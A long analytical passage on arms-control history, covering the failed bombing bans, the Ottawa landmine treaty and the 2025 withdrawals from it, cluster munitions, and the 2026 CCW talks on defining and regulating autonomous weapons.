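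When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany all promised to refrain if their enemies did. By 1942 British bombers were routinely attacking whole districts of German cities to break civilian morale. After the war, the Nuremberg prosecutors brought no charges over bombing. Telford Taylor, one of the prosecutors, later explained that both sides had bombed too extensively and ruthlessly for the issue to form part of the trials.

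### The timing dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive.

Campaigning early against a weapon helps because few officers or manufacturers have a stake in it yet, but there are also no victims to show. In 1899, the American delegate Alfred Mahan opposed a proposed ban on gas shells by arguing that since nobody had yet developed them, nobody could prove they were cruel.

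Drafters also have to guess what forms a technology will take. The 1868 definition was too narrow to cover expanding bullets. In 1899 the phrase "other new methods" was broad enough to cover the aeroplane, four years before the Wright brothers flew one. Better drafting would not have saved the ban on bombing, which failed because states stopped wanting it.

At the late stage there is plenty of evidence, but armies have bought the weapon, trained with it and planned around it. Watts found that states sometimes restrict widely deployed weapons but resist banning them for a long time. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and took decades to produce treaties. Watts is cautious about inferring that undeployed weapons are easy to ban. States are unlikely to deploy a weapon that plainly breaks the law, so some weapons may have stayed out of service because they were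 already unacceptable.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that a ban is easiest to win between the two stages, in a "viability window" when a battle-ready weapon looks imminent but no army has used it. Governments can no longer dismiss the weapon as fantasy, and they fear it will spread quickly, but none depends on it yet. The essay's example is blinding lasers, which many states ignored until manufacturers offered them for sale in 1995. Explosive bullets also fit, since the ban came a year after the Russians made a version that would explode in a body.

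Bombing from the air does not fit this pattern. States accepted a ban in 1899, when effective bombers were still some way off, but several of the most important states abandoned it in 1907, when bombers were close. When a weapon is imminent, governments fear that others will have it but also hope to have it themselves. The fear was stronger with lasers, partly because senior American officers did not much want the weapon, while the hope was stronger in France, Germany and Italy in 1907. Campaigning when a weapon is imminent probably helps if the main obstacle is indifference, but it may hurt if the main obstacle is that states want the weapon.

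The essay concedes that military benefits may overwhelm any attempt at control, but adds that a treaty without the United States and Russia would still help stigmatize autonomous weapons. It is also hard to know when the viability window for a ban is open, because armies develop weapons in secret and forecasts of new technology are often wrong. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes such weapons causing daily casualties in Ukraine while governments were still deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. If there was a window for banning them, much of it has passed.

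### Whether a failed ban helps later law

If early rules have value even when they fail, advocates have less reason to wait for the right moment. The history of bombing gives some support to the idea that they do. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court judging the atomic bombings treated the rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. An ICRC casebook also counts large parts of them as customary law. Efforts to ban poison gas followed a similar path. Armies broke an 1899 ban on gas shells in the First World War, but states returned to the subject in 1925 and again in 1993, when they agreed to a convention with what a Hoover Institution essay calls "intrusive verification powers".

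Von Bernstorff and Mensching draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history of bombing. The 1907 rule banned attacks on undefended towns outright. When states finally wrote detailed rules to protect civilians from bombing, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they prohibited attacks whose expected civilian losses would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. This replaced a clear prohibition with a judgement left to commanders. During the negotiations, the Red Cross representative defended the weaker wording by citing the failure of the 1923 draft, and said that a good text was useless if states did not sign it and carry it out.

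This comparison makes the old law look slightly better than it was, since that law let armies bombard defended towns after a warning. The 1977 protocol also prohibited reprisals against civilians, closing a loophole that governments had used in the First World War. Still, it came 54 years after the draft rules, and after the destruction of Dresden and Hiroshima.

A failed rule can also do harm by making what it was supposed to prevent look respectable. In 1925 the American army captain Elbridge Colby predicted that a commander under the 1923 rules would be glad if a raid lowered enemy morale, but would speak only of military objectives and "wave the document as his justification". Another American commentator, Paul Whitcomb Williams, called the rules "worse than useless" for this reason. The political scientist James Garner thought them better than nothing, since they might deter somebody.

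The claim that failed laws help later ones is hard to refute as it stands, because a lawyer can find a precedent for almost any rule, whether or not the precedent was needed. The principle that armies should spare civilians is older than the military balloon, and it might have led to the 1977 protocol without the drafts of 1899 and 1923. All three cases in the 2025 article had early rules, so they can't show what happens without them. A fairer test would compare similar weapons with and without early rules to see which ended up with stronger law. Landmines and cluster munitions are some evidence against the claim, since states banned both by treaty without having banned either before its use in war.

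The claim would also be weaker if later negotiators cited a failed rule as a reason to lower their demands, as happened in the 1970s, or if armies used it as an excuse, as Colby expected. The 1868 declaration on explosive bullets is a much better example of early law helping, because Britain had to argue against a text it had signed. But that declaration had not failed, since states had adopted it and largely kept to it. It is therefore evidence for winning a narrow ban early, but hardly any evidence that a failed attempt at a broad ban helps.

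## Coalition and forum: the landmine treaty

Anti-personnel landmines were already legal, cheap and used by armies all over the world when campaigners set out to ban them, yet the campaign won a treaty in five years. Accounts usually credit the coalition behind the campaign and the forum where governments negotiated.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls such mines inherently indiscriminate, because whoever lays one cannot choose who will set it off, and it can kill a farmer decades after the war. An army can reduce this harm by fencing, mapping and later clearing its minefields, but its soldiers can't control whom a mine hits when it explodes the way they can aim a rifle.

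### The parts of a coalition

The groups that found a campaign decide what it will demand. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Handicap International fitted amputees with artificial limbs, and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG) cleared mines. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had investigated mine injuries in Cambodia. The other two were the German relief organization Medico International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. All six had seen what mines did in places where they worked, and they demanded a complete ban.

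The political scientist Charli Carpenter has argued that a weapon seldom becomes an international issue until a few well-connected organizations adopt it, because donors, journalists and smaller groups follow their lead. Scholars call these organizations gatekeepers, and the main ones in arms campaigns are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch was part of the landmine campaign from the start, and the ICRC called for a ban in February 1994.

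A coalition also needs a champion state, a government that leads the cause among other governments. Private groups can lobby at a conference, but only a government can convene one and formally propose a treaty. Canada played this role for landmines, with help from Norway, Austria, Belgium and South Africa.

Experts supply facts that officials can't easily dismiss, and survivors show what those facts mean for the people affected. Tun Channareth, who lost both legs to a mine in Cambodia, became one of the campaign's best-known speakers. He was still campaigning in June 2025, when he handed the president of the treaty's members an appeal addressed to governments that planned to leave the treaty.

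### Changing the argument about mines

Doctors supplied some of the first evidence against landmines. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (1991), the surgeons Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver analysed 757 patients from two hospitals for the war-wounded. People who had stepped on a buried mine nearly always lost a foot or a leg, and they needed more blood and operating time than other mine patients. Campaigners could take data like these to health ministries as well as defence ministries.

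Some of the campaign's numbers were less reliable. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the Norwegian Nobel Committee said in 1997 that probably more than a hundred million anti-personnel mines were scattered over several continents. Many professional deminers came to think this estimate was much too high, but the hospital records did not depend on it.

Evidence that mines hurt people left open whether armies needed them, so the ICRC commissioned a military study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, and published it in 1996 as *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Armies also rarely laid and recorded the mines as their own manuals required, and the mines often injured the troops who had laid them. Dozens of officers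 from several countries endorsed the conclusions. In an open letter to President Clinton in April 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, said that a ban would be militarily responsible.

The study came from an organization that already wanted a ban, and serving American commanders kept insisting that they needed mines to slow a North Korean invasion. But the study could help without persuading everyone, because a defence minister who was inclined to give up mines could now cite soldiers in support.

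### The weak result of 1996

Governments had discussed mines for decades without banning them. According to Project Ploughshares, the 1949 Geneva Conventions dealt only with who should clear mines. Few states joined the CCW's 1980 protocol, and compliance was poor.

The revised protocol that the CCW's parties agreed on in May 1996 still restricted anti-personnel mines rather than banning them. Armies had to make the mines detectable. Mines laid outside a fenced, marked and guarded area had to self-destruct within a set time, as did all mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. States could delay meeting some of these requirements for nine years. The revision extended the rules to civil wars, where armies and rebels were laying many mines, but campaigners saw it as permission to keep using mines with better technology.

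The voting rule explains much of this result. Imagine ten governments, ranked from the most to the least reluctant to accept a strict ban. Under consensus, the text can be no stricter than the most reluctant government will accept. A two-thirds rule requires only seven votes, so the fourth most reluctant government sets the limit. Now suppose the organizers admit only governments that already accept the goal, and the three most reluctant stay away. Two-thirds of the remaining seven is five votes, so the sixth most reluctant of the original ten sets the limit.

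The strictness comes at a price, because a government that has been shut out or outvoted does not have to join the treaty.

### The Ottawa Process

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a strategy conference in Ottawa with 50 participating states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty banning landmines. He hadn't cleared this with the other governments, and no draft treaty existed. According to the Canadian Library of Parliament's account, cited in Global Rift, the method combined a partnership with campaigners, a group of like-minded small and middle-sized powers, and a decision to bypass the UN's consensus forums.

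Austria wrote a draft treaty, and governments worked on it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiation in Oslo in September 1997. Governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban to take part fully in Oslo, though others could attend as observers.

| | CCW review, 1995–96 | Ottawa Process, 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Full participants | All parties to the Convention | Governments that endorsed a total ban |
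| Decisions | By consensus | By two-thirds vote if consensus failed |
| Result | Restrictions on mines | Ban on anti-personnel mines |
| China, India, Russia, United States | All four later accepted the revised protocol | All four stayed out |

The United States joined the process only in August 1997. Its conditions in Oslo were an exception for the Korean Peninsula, a nine-year delay, a definition that would exclude the small mines it packed around its anti-tank mines, and a right for members to withdraw when their supreme national interests were at stake. In the CCW, any one of these could have held up the whole text. In Oslo the other delegates refused them and could have outvoted the United States, so the Americans withdrew their proposals. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without a vote.

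A few weeks later the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Representatives of 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999.

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations, which are exceptions a state writes for itself when it joins. It does not cover mines meant for vehicles, and armies may keep some anti-personnel mines for training.

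An exception for Korea would have brought the United States, with the world's strongest army, into the treaty. It would also have invited India, Pakistan and others to ask for exceptions on their own borders, and members could no longer have called the weapon unacceptable everywhere. Most campaigners thought American membership was not worth these drawbacks. The case for the exception rests on the weaker protocol, which all four large powers in the table above joined. But Russia has mined Ukraine on a huge scale despite belonging to that protocol, so a restriction may achieve little even with the right members.

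### What the treaty achieved

The treaty had 166 members by November 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Lebanon joined in 2026 and five European states left, bringing the total to 162. Ninety-four members have reported destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Global Rift adds that 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

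The destruction of 55 million stockpiled mines is good evidence of changed behaviour. Some of the mines were old and armies might have scrapped them anyway, but it is hard to believe they would have scrapped them all.

Casualties are a harder measure to read. The Monitor, the campaign's research arm, counted about 25 a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Its annual editions give these totals since 2020:

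| Year | People recorded killed or injured |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

These totals include victims of unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and monitors miss many cases in wartime. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar in 2025 and 1,602 for Syria. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they account for just over half of the world total. In Syria the number rose by more than 50 percent as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government and set off explosives left from the war. Even if a treaty stopped all new mine-laying tomorrow, the full effect on casualty figures would take years to appear.

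Mines made by armed groups caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Factory-made anti-personnel mines, the kind governments buy, caused 1,540, which was three times the figure for 2020 and the highest since 2011. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the amount of land cleared or released as safe fell in 2025.

The Monitor found that four governments outside the treaty used mines between mid-2024 and October 2025: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999. Among members, Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying their stockpiles, in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and both still hold mines. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. The Monitor belongs to a campaign that wants the treaty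 to succeed, so its willingness to publish these problems makes its reports of progress more credible.

### Stigma or dispensability

Supporters argue that the treaty restrains even governments that never joined it. They say the ban made mines shameful, so any government that uses them damages its reputation and has to explain itself to its allies. Matúšů (2026), in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, told the members that the treaty had created a norm and a stigma "reaching far beyond States Parties alone."

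The United States is their best example. It suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in October 1992, the month the campaign began. In 2022 the Biden administration promised that, outside the Korean Peninsula, it would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The promise used the treaty's own wording, although the United States had refused to sign it. Production has shrunk as well. The Monitor lists only 12 countries that make anti-personnel mines or have not ruled it out, and it lists only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as likely to be actively producing or developing them.

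Sceptics reply that states gave up a weapon they did not need. Crootof made the same objection about blinding lasers, and the list of non-members gives it some support. The list includes India, Pakistan, the two Koreas, Israel, Iran, Armenia and Azerbaijan, all of which have fought a neighbour or expect to. States that joined kept their anti-vehicle mines, which matter more against an armoured attack. American restraint also brought little military disadvantage while American forces fought wars that did not call for defensive minefields. When Ukraine needed to slow Russian infantry in November 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines, contradicting its own policy.

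But the sceptics' account doesn't fit every member. Finland has a long border with Russia and for years refused to join because it regarded mines as essential to its defence. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. Greece and Türkiye, which have come close to war several times, joined on the same day in 2003, so neither had to worry that the other would keep the weapon. This suggests governments can give up a useful weapon if their rival does too.

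Project Ploughshares takes a middle position, suggesting that negotiating a humanitarian rule can itself lower the military value governments see in a weapon. If so, need and stigma are not separate causes, because armies that expect to lose their mines will buy other weapons and change their plans, and a few years later they can manage without mines.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested these explanations. Russian forces have used anti-personnel mines throughout the war. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) describes photographs that Russian forces posted of mines for delivery by drone. In 2023 Russia became the first country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024).

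On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern flank. Finland followed on 1 April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. No state had left before. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines again.

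The members nearest to Russia left once they felt threatened, but this supports the sceptics less than it first appears, because the armed forces of three of those members had earlier played down the need for anti-personnel mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces assessed whether to leave and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, explained that mines were only a small part of a barrier and did little against mechanized infantry, and that soldiers would have to watch the minefields around the clock even in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. Finland's military had stated in 2022 that it did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

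Frightened governments may have been unwilling to rule out any weapon, even one of modest value, and may have wanted Russia and their own voters to see that. The public record fits this explanation at least as well as the claim that mines had become indispensable. If they had, the generals would probably have asked for them first. But the generals may have changed their minds as they studied the fighting in Ukraine, and they may have been reluctant to contradict what was then government policy. Finland reviewed the question again in March 2025 but did not publish the review, so outsiders can't tell what its army advised by then.

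Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone did not decide whether a country left. Norway had helped to lead the campaign and hosted the final negotiations, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than it embarrassed Latvia. Stigma ought to work roughly this way, deterring some governments more than others, with a sufficiently worried government accepting it.

The treaty's exit clause may have led the five states to withdraw sooner. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. A government that expects to be invaded therefore has a reason to withdraw before a war starts.

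### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Ukraine relied on a rule of general treaty law that sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined the landmine treaty trusting in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the treaty's phrase "under any circumstances" includes an invasion, and that Ukraine knew when it joined that it could make no exceptions. The campaign also argues that another article of general treaty law bars Ukraine's argument in wartime.

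The campaign has the stronger legal argument, because a ban that members could suspend when attacked would protect very few people. Ukraine's complaint is about fairness. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Older agreements allowed for enemies who weren't bound by the same rules. The 1868 declaration on explosive bullets, for example, stopped applying as soon as a non-member joined the war. The landmine treaty binds its members whatever their enemy does, which protects civilians better but puts a much heavier burden on a country fighting for survival.

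The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025, according to *States Parties Affirm* by Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which clears mines. Norway, Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia also filed formal objections. None of them could force Ukraine to comply, and few governments would have wanted to punish it. The Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

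At the end of 2026, more than four-fifths of the world's states still belonged to the treaty. Lebanon had joined during a conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents its decision as an example to other governments. But the members that left were among the few that expected to need landmines soon, so their departure is better evidence of how well the ban holds under pressure than the continued membership of countries that face no invasion.

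### Cluster munitions

The landmine campaign's methods worked again for cluster munitions. After CCW states failed to agree on the weapons in 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and campaigners again worked alongside them. MAG describes the resulting 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as inspired by the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join this treaty either.

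Of the five states that later left the landmine treaty, only Lithuania had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it had no cluster munitions to give up. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had stayed out. This fits the sceptics' argument better than the landmine case does, because most of the governments that feared Russia had never joined the ban. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which soon used them against Russian troops. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the convention a year later.

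The withdrawal, the first by any member, took effect on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later, Lithuania's defence minister signed the joint recommendation to leave the landmine treaty.

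## Drawing a clear line: autonomous weapons

Campaigners against lasers and landmines could point to a specific object and explain what was wrong with it, which has been much harder for campaigners against autonomous weapons. Governments have argued since 2014 about which weapons select and attack targets on their own. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of private groups formed in 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons.

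### What a definition must do

A ban needs a definition that includes the weapons people fear and excludes the ones they accept, since a state that depends on an accepted weapon won't join a treaty that forbids it. Soldiers, inspectors and journalists also have to be able to recognize a banned weapon.

The landmine treaty draws a fairly clear line. It covers mines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles, and a deminer can usually tell the two apart. Whether the laser protocol covers a weapon depends on what its designers intended, which is harder to see from outside, but a laser built to blind is at least a distinct product.

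Autonomy is a function, as Rosert and Sauer point out, and an army can add it to almost any weapon. Suppose a pilot steers an armed drone by radio. The manufacturer adds software that keeps following a vehicle once the pilot has picked it, so the drone can finish its attack if the enemy jams the radio. A later update lets the drone search an area for vehicles and pick one itself. The drone looks the same throughout and carries the same explosive. Most people would say the last update made it autonomous, but the army could switch that feature on for one mission and off for the next.

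Autonomous weapons also don't leave a characteristic wound, unlike mines and lasers. Someone hit by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as someone hit by a piloted one, so researchers can't use hospital records to count the people autonomous weapons have hurt.

### Three weapons and four possible lines

Three existing weapons show how hard it is to draw the line. An anti-personnel landmine lies in the ground until somebody sets it off. A ship's missile defence, once its crew switches it to automatic, detects and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

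| Possible line | Landmine | Ship's missile defence | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses artificial intelligence | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Arguable | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes |
| Targets people | Yes | No | No, though people may be near the radar |
| Attacks without human supervision | Yes | No, the crew can watch and stop it | Largely, after launch |

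A ban on weapons that use artificial intelligence would single out the wrong feature, because defensive systems like the one on the ship have chosen and fired at targets without it for decades. Rosert and Sauer also count the Harpy as fully autonomous, so campaigners who describe autonomous weapons as future technology are wrong.

Drafters have made the most progress with the second line, which defines a weapon by what it does. The idea came from American military doctrine, and both the campaign and the ICRC later adopted it. By December 2025 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on such a definition in its *Rolling text* (2025). The definition describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

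That wording was contentious. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, the chair restored the word "identify" and deleted a passage explaining what "lethal" meant. Some delegations feared that "identify" would narrow the definition. Their worry is reasonable, because a landmine's fuse responds to pressure and arguably identifies nothing, and the maker of another crude sensor-triggered weapon could argue the same.

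The final version, in paragraph 25 of the group's report, excludes weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group understood this exclusion to apply when officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, but not when they give it a class of targets and let it decide which members of the class to attack. A Harpy sent to find any radar in an area is therefore an autonomous weapon, and so is a ship's defence set to shoot at any incoming missile, but the drone that follows a vehicle its pilot chose is not.

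ICRC (2026), a working paper for the August session, called this definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. The definition is clear enough for delegates to know which weapons they are discussing. But it can't be the definition of a banned weapon, because it includes missile defences that navies rely on and hardly anybody wants to abolish. States would still have to decide which of the weapons it covers to ban.

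### A borrowed strategy

Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They looked at how campaigners described the problem, whom they recruited or pressured, and where they asked governments to negotiate.

The campaign against autonomous weapons had stronger support among organizations than among governments. Human Rights Watch had taken up the cause, the ICRC was engaged, and the coalition had grown to 160 organizations in 66 countries. But only 30 of the CCW's members supported the campaign's demand, no state had come forward to champion it, and Norway and Canada, which had led earlier campaigns, were fairly quiet.

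The study's main criticism was that campaigners had reused an argument that worked against landmines, that the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants. But software, unlike a landmine, might get better at this. If machines one day make that distinction as well as human soldiers do, the campaign will have lost its main argument. The name "killer robots" had a similar drawback. It attracted journalists, who illustrated their stories with pictures of the Terminator, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, so opponents could say that the talks were premature.

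The study recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurately the machine shoots. They should ask for a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They should also press the CCW to decide by majority vote, as its rules arguably allow, rather than move the talks elsewhere before enough governments were ready to follow.

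The second recommendation relies on "meaningful human control", an idea that the British group Article 36 introduced. It means, roughly, that a person should have enough information, time and authority over an attack to be truly responsible for it. A duty to keep such control would apply to every weapon, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular drone belonged to a forbidden category.

Requiring human control solves one problem of definition but creates another. If an officer has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer-generated list, a human makes every decision, but it's doubtful that the officer controls anything. A treaty would have to settle how much time and information is enough, and Rosert and Sauer themselves call the concept "still quite fuzzy". States can accept a duty of human control more easily than a ban, partly because violations are harder to recognize.

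Their comparison also has limits. Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so the study can't show whether campaigns with badly fitting arguments tend to fail, and they say their method doesn't reveal which features matter most. States may have resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons simply because they wanted the weapons, as Crootof's account of the laser ban would predict. If so, a better argument would have changed little. But the criticism did not come from opponents of the cause, since Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group of academics who first warned about these weapons.

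### Prohibiting some and regulating the rest

Campaigners had started to move toward a duty of human control in a 2019 paper on what a treaty should contain, before the study appeared. Stop Killer Robots now calls for new law "to ensure human control over force", and it campaigns against what it calls digital dehumanisation, which is close to the argument from dignity. It still invites people to sign a petition for a treaty banning killer robots, although its demand has become more complicated than that slogan suggests.

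The ICRC went further in separating weapons to ban from weapons to restrict. In 2020 it was still moving toward calling for new law. It now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restrict all others.

This two-part proposal handles the three test weapons better than a single definition does. The ship's missile defence would stay legal, and so would a Harpy if its users obeyed limits on where and how long it searched. A weapon that waited for people and attacked whoever came by, as a landmine does, would be illegal. A state can therefore accept the ICRC's bans without giving up the autonomous weapons it has relied on longest.

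A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would be easier to obtain than a ban on those that target people. Commanders have little use for weapons whose behavior they can't predict, so they would lose little under the first ban, though for the same reason it might change little. They would lose much more under a ban on targeting people, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets in a modern war. That ban would also be easier to evade, since an army could kill drivers without breaking it by programming drones to attack their trucks.

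The report that the expert group adopted in September 2026 includes neither ban. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a news report that draws on the conference documents, the group recommended ways for states to comply with existing law. The group said states should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and length of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. The ICRC complained that the group had done little more than restate general principles, and that the ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped even though many states supported it.

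### Thirteen years of mandates

States have taken up autonomous weapons in the CCW in small steps. Each step was a mandate, a decision on what delegates may work on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records the decision to replace them with a formal expert group.

| Year of decision | What states agreed to do |
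|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold informal meetings to discuss questions about the technology |
| 2016 | Set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017 |
| 2019 | Consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Write the instrument itself and report in 2028 |

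The 2021 mandate (United Nations, 2022) badly disappointed campaigners. Stop Killer Robots said it fell "shockingly short of the outcome the world needs". The 2023 mandate at least produced a text, a set of elements that the Dutch chair drafted and revised from session to session. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told delegates in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations.

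Political support grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to negotiate from. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 66 were members of the CCW, according to a campaign briefing (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By the middle of the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. These numbers measure slightly different things, since a government can want binding rules without liking a particular draft or wanting a ban. Even so, support had grown well beyond the 30 states of 2020.

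### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate was about to expire, so the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

Governments arrived with very different proposals. Seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a new protocol in twenty-five days of meetings during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees suggested fifteen days of meetings a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of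 2029.

A vote in New York on 29 October had shown how few governments were openly opposed. A committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

In Geneva, Russia's objection alone blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still told the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the second phrase had been removed. Løvold writes for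 the advocacy group Lex International, which wants a treaty, and the final document does not record who objected to what. But Reuters also attributes the weak result to Russian opposition, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). According to Reuters, around 100 states wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

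The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on all this by consensus, so any state that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives the same account of the outcome. It quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The half-full view has some merit, because the experts now have to write a full document, whereas the 2023 mandate required only elements of one. But most of the governments at the talks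 had wanted a treaty, and they did not even get a promise to negotiate one.

Rosert and Sauer's third recommendation, majority voting, has therefore made no progress in the CCW. Their advice against leaving the forum also looks weaker than it did in 2020. They cited a rule of thumb that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of the world's states support it, including some influential ones, and a hundred states is about half of the total. Austria and Belgium, both among the seven sponsors, also helped to lead the landmine campaign, so a small group of champion states may already exist.

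The argument for staying is that a treaty written elsewhere would probably not include the states that matter most. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of countries with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 explains the underlying fear that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. Ukraine makes the same complaint about the landmine treaty.

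### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty usually argue that the laws of war already forbid weapons that kill indiscriminately. Any attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian losses, and a commander who sends out a machine that can't comply breaks the law just as one who shells a market does. On this view, a new treaty would add nothing, except perhaps a ban on some weapon that could have been used lawfully.

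They also argue that autonomy may save civilians' lives. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge. An army can let it wait for a better look at a target, because losing it costs only money. Software may also eventually aim more precisely than people. In its paper for the November conference, the United States argued that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it at once and revise it as the technology changed.

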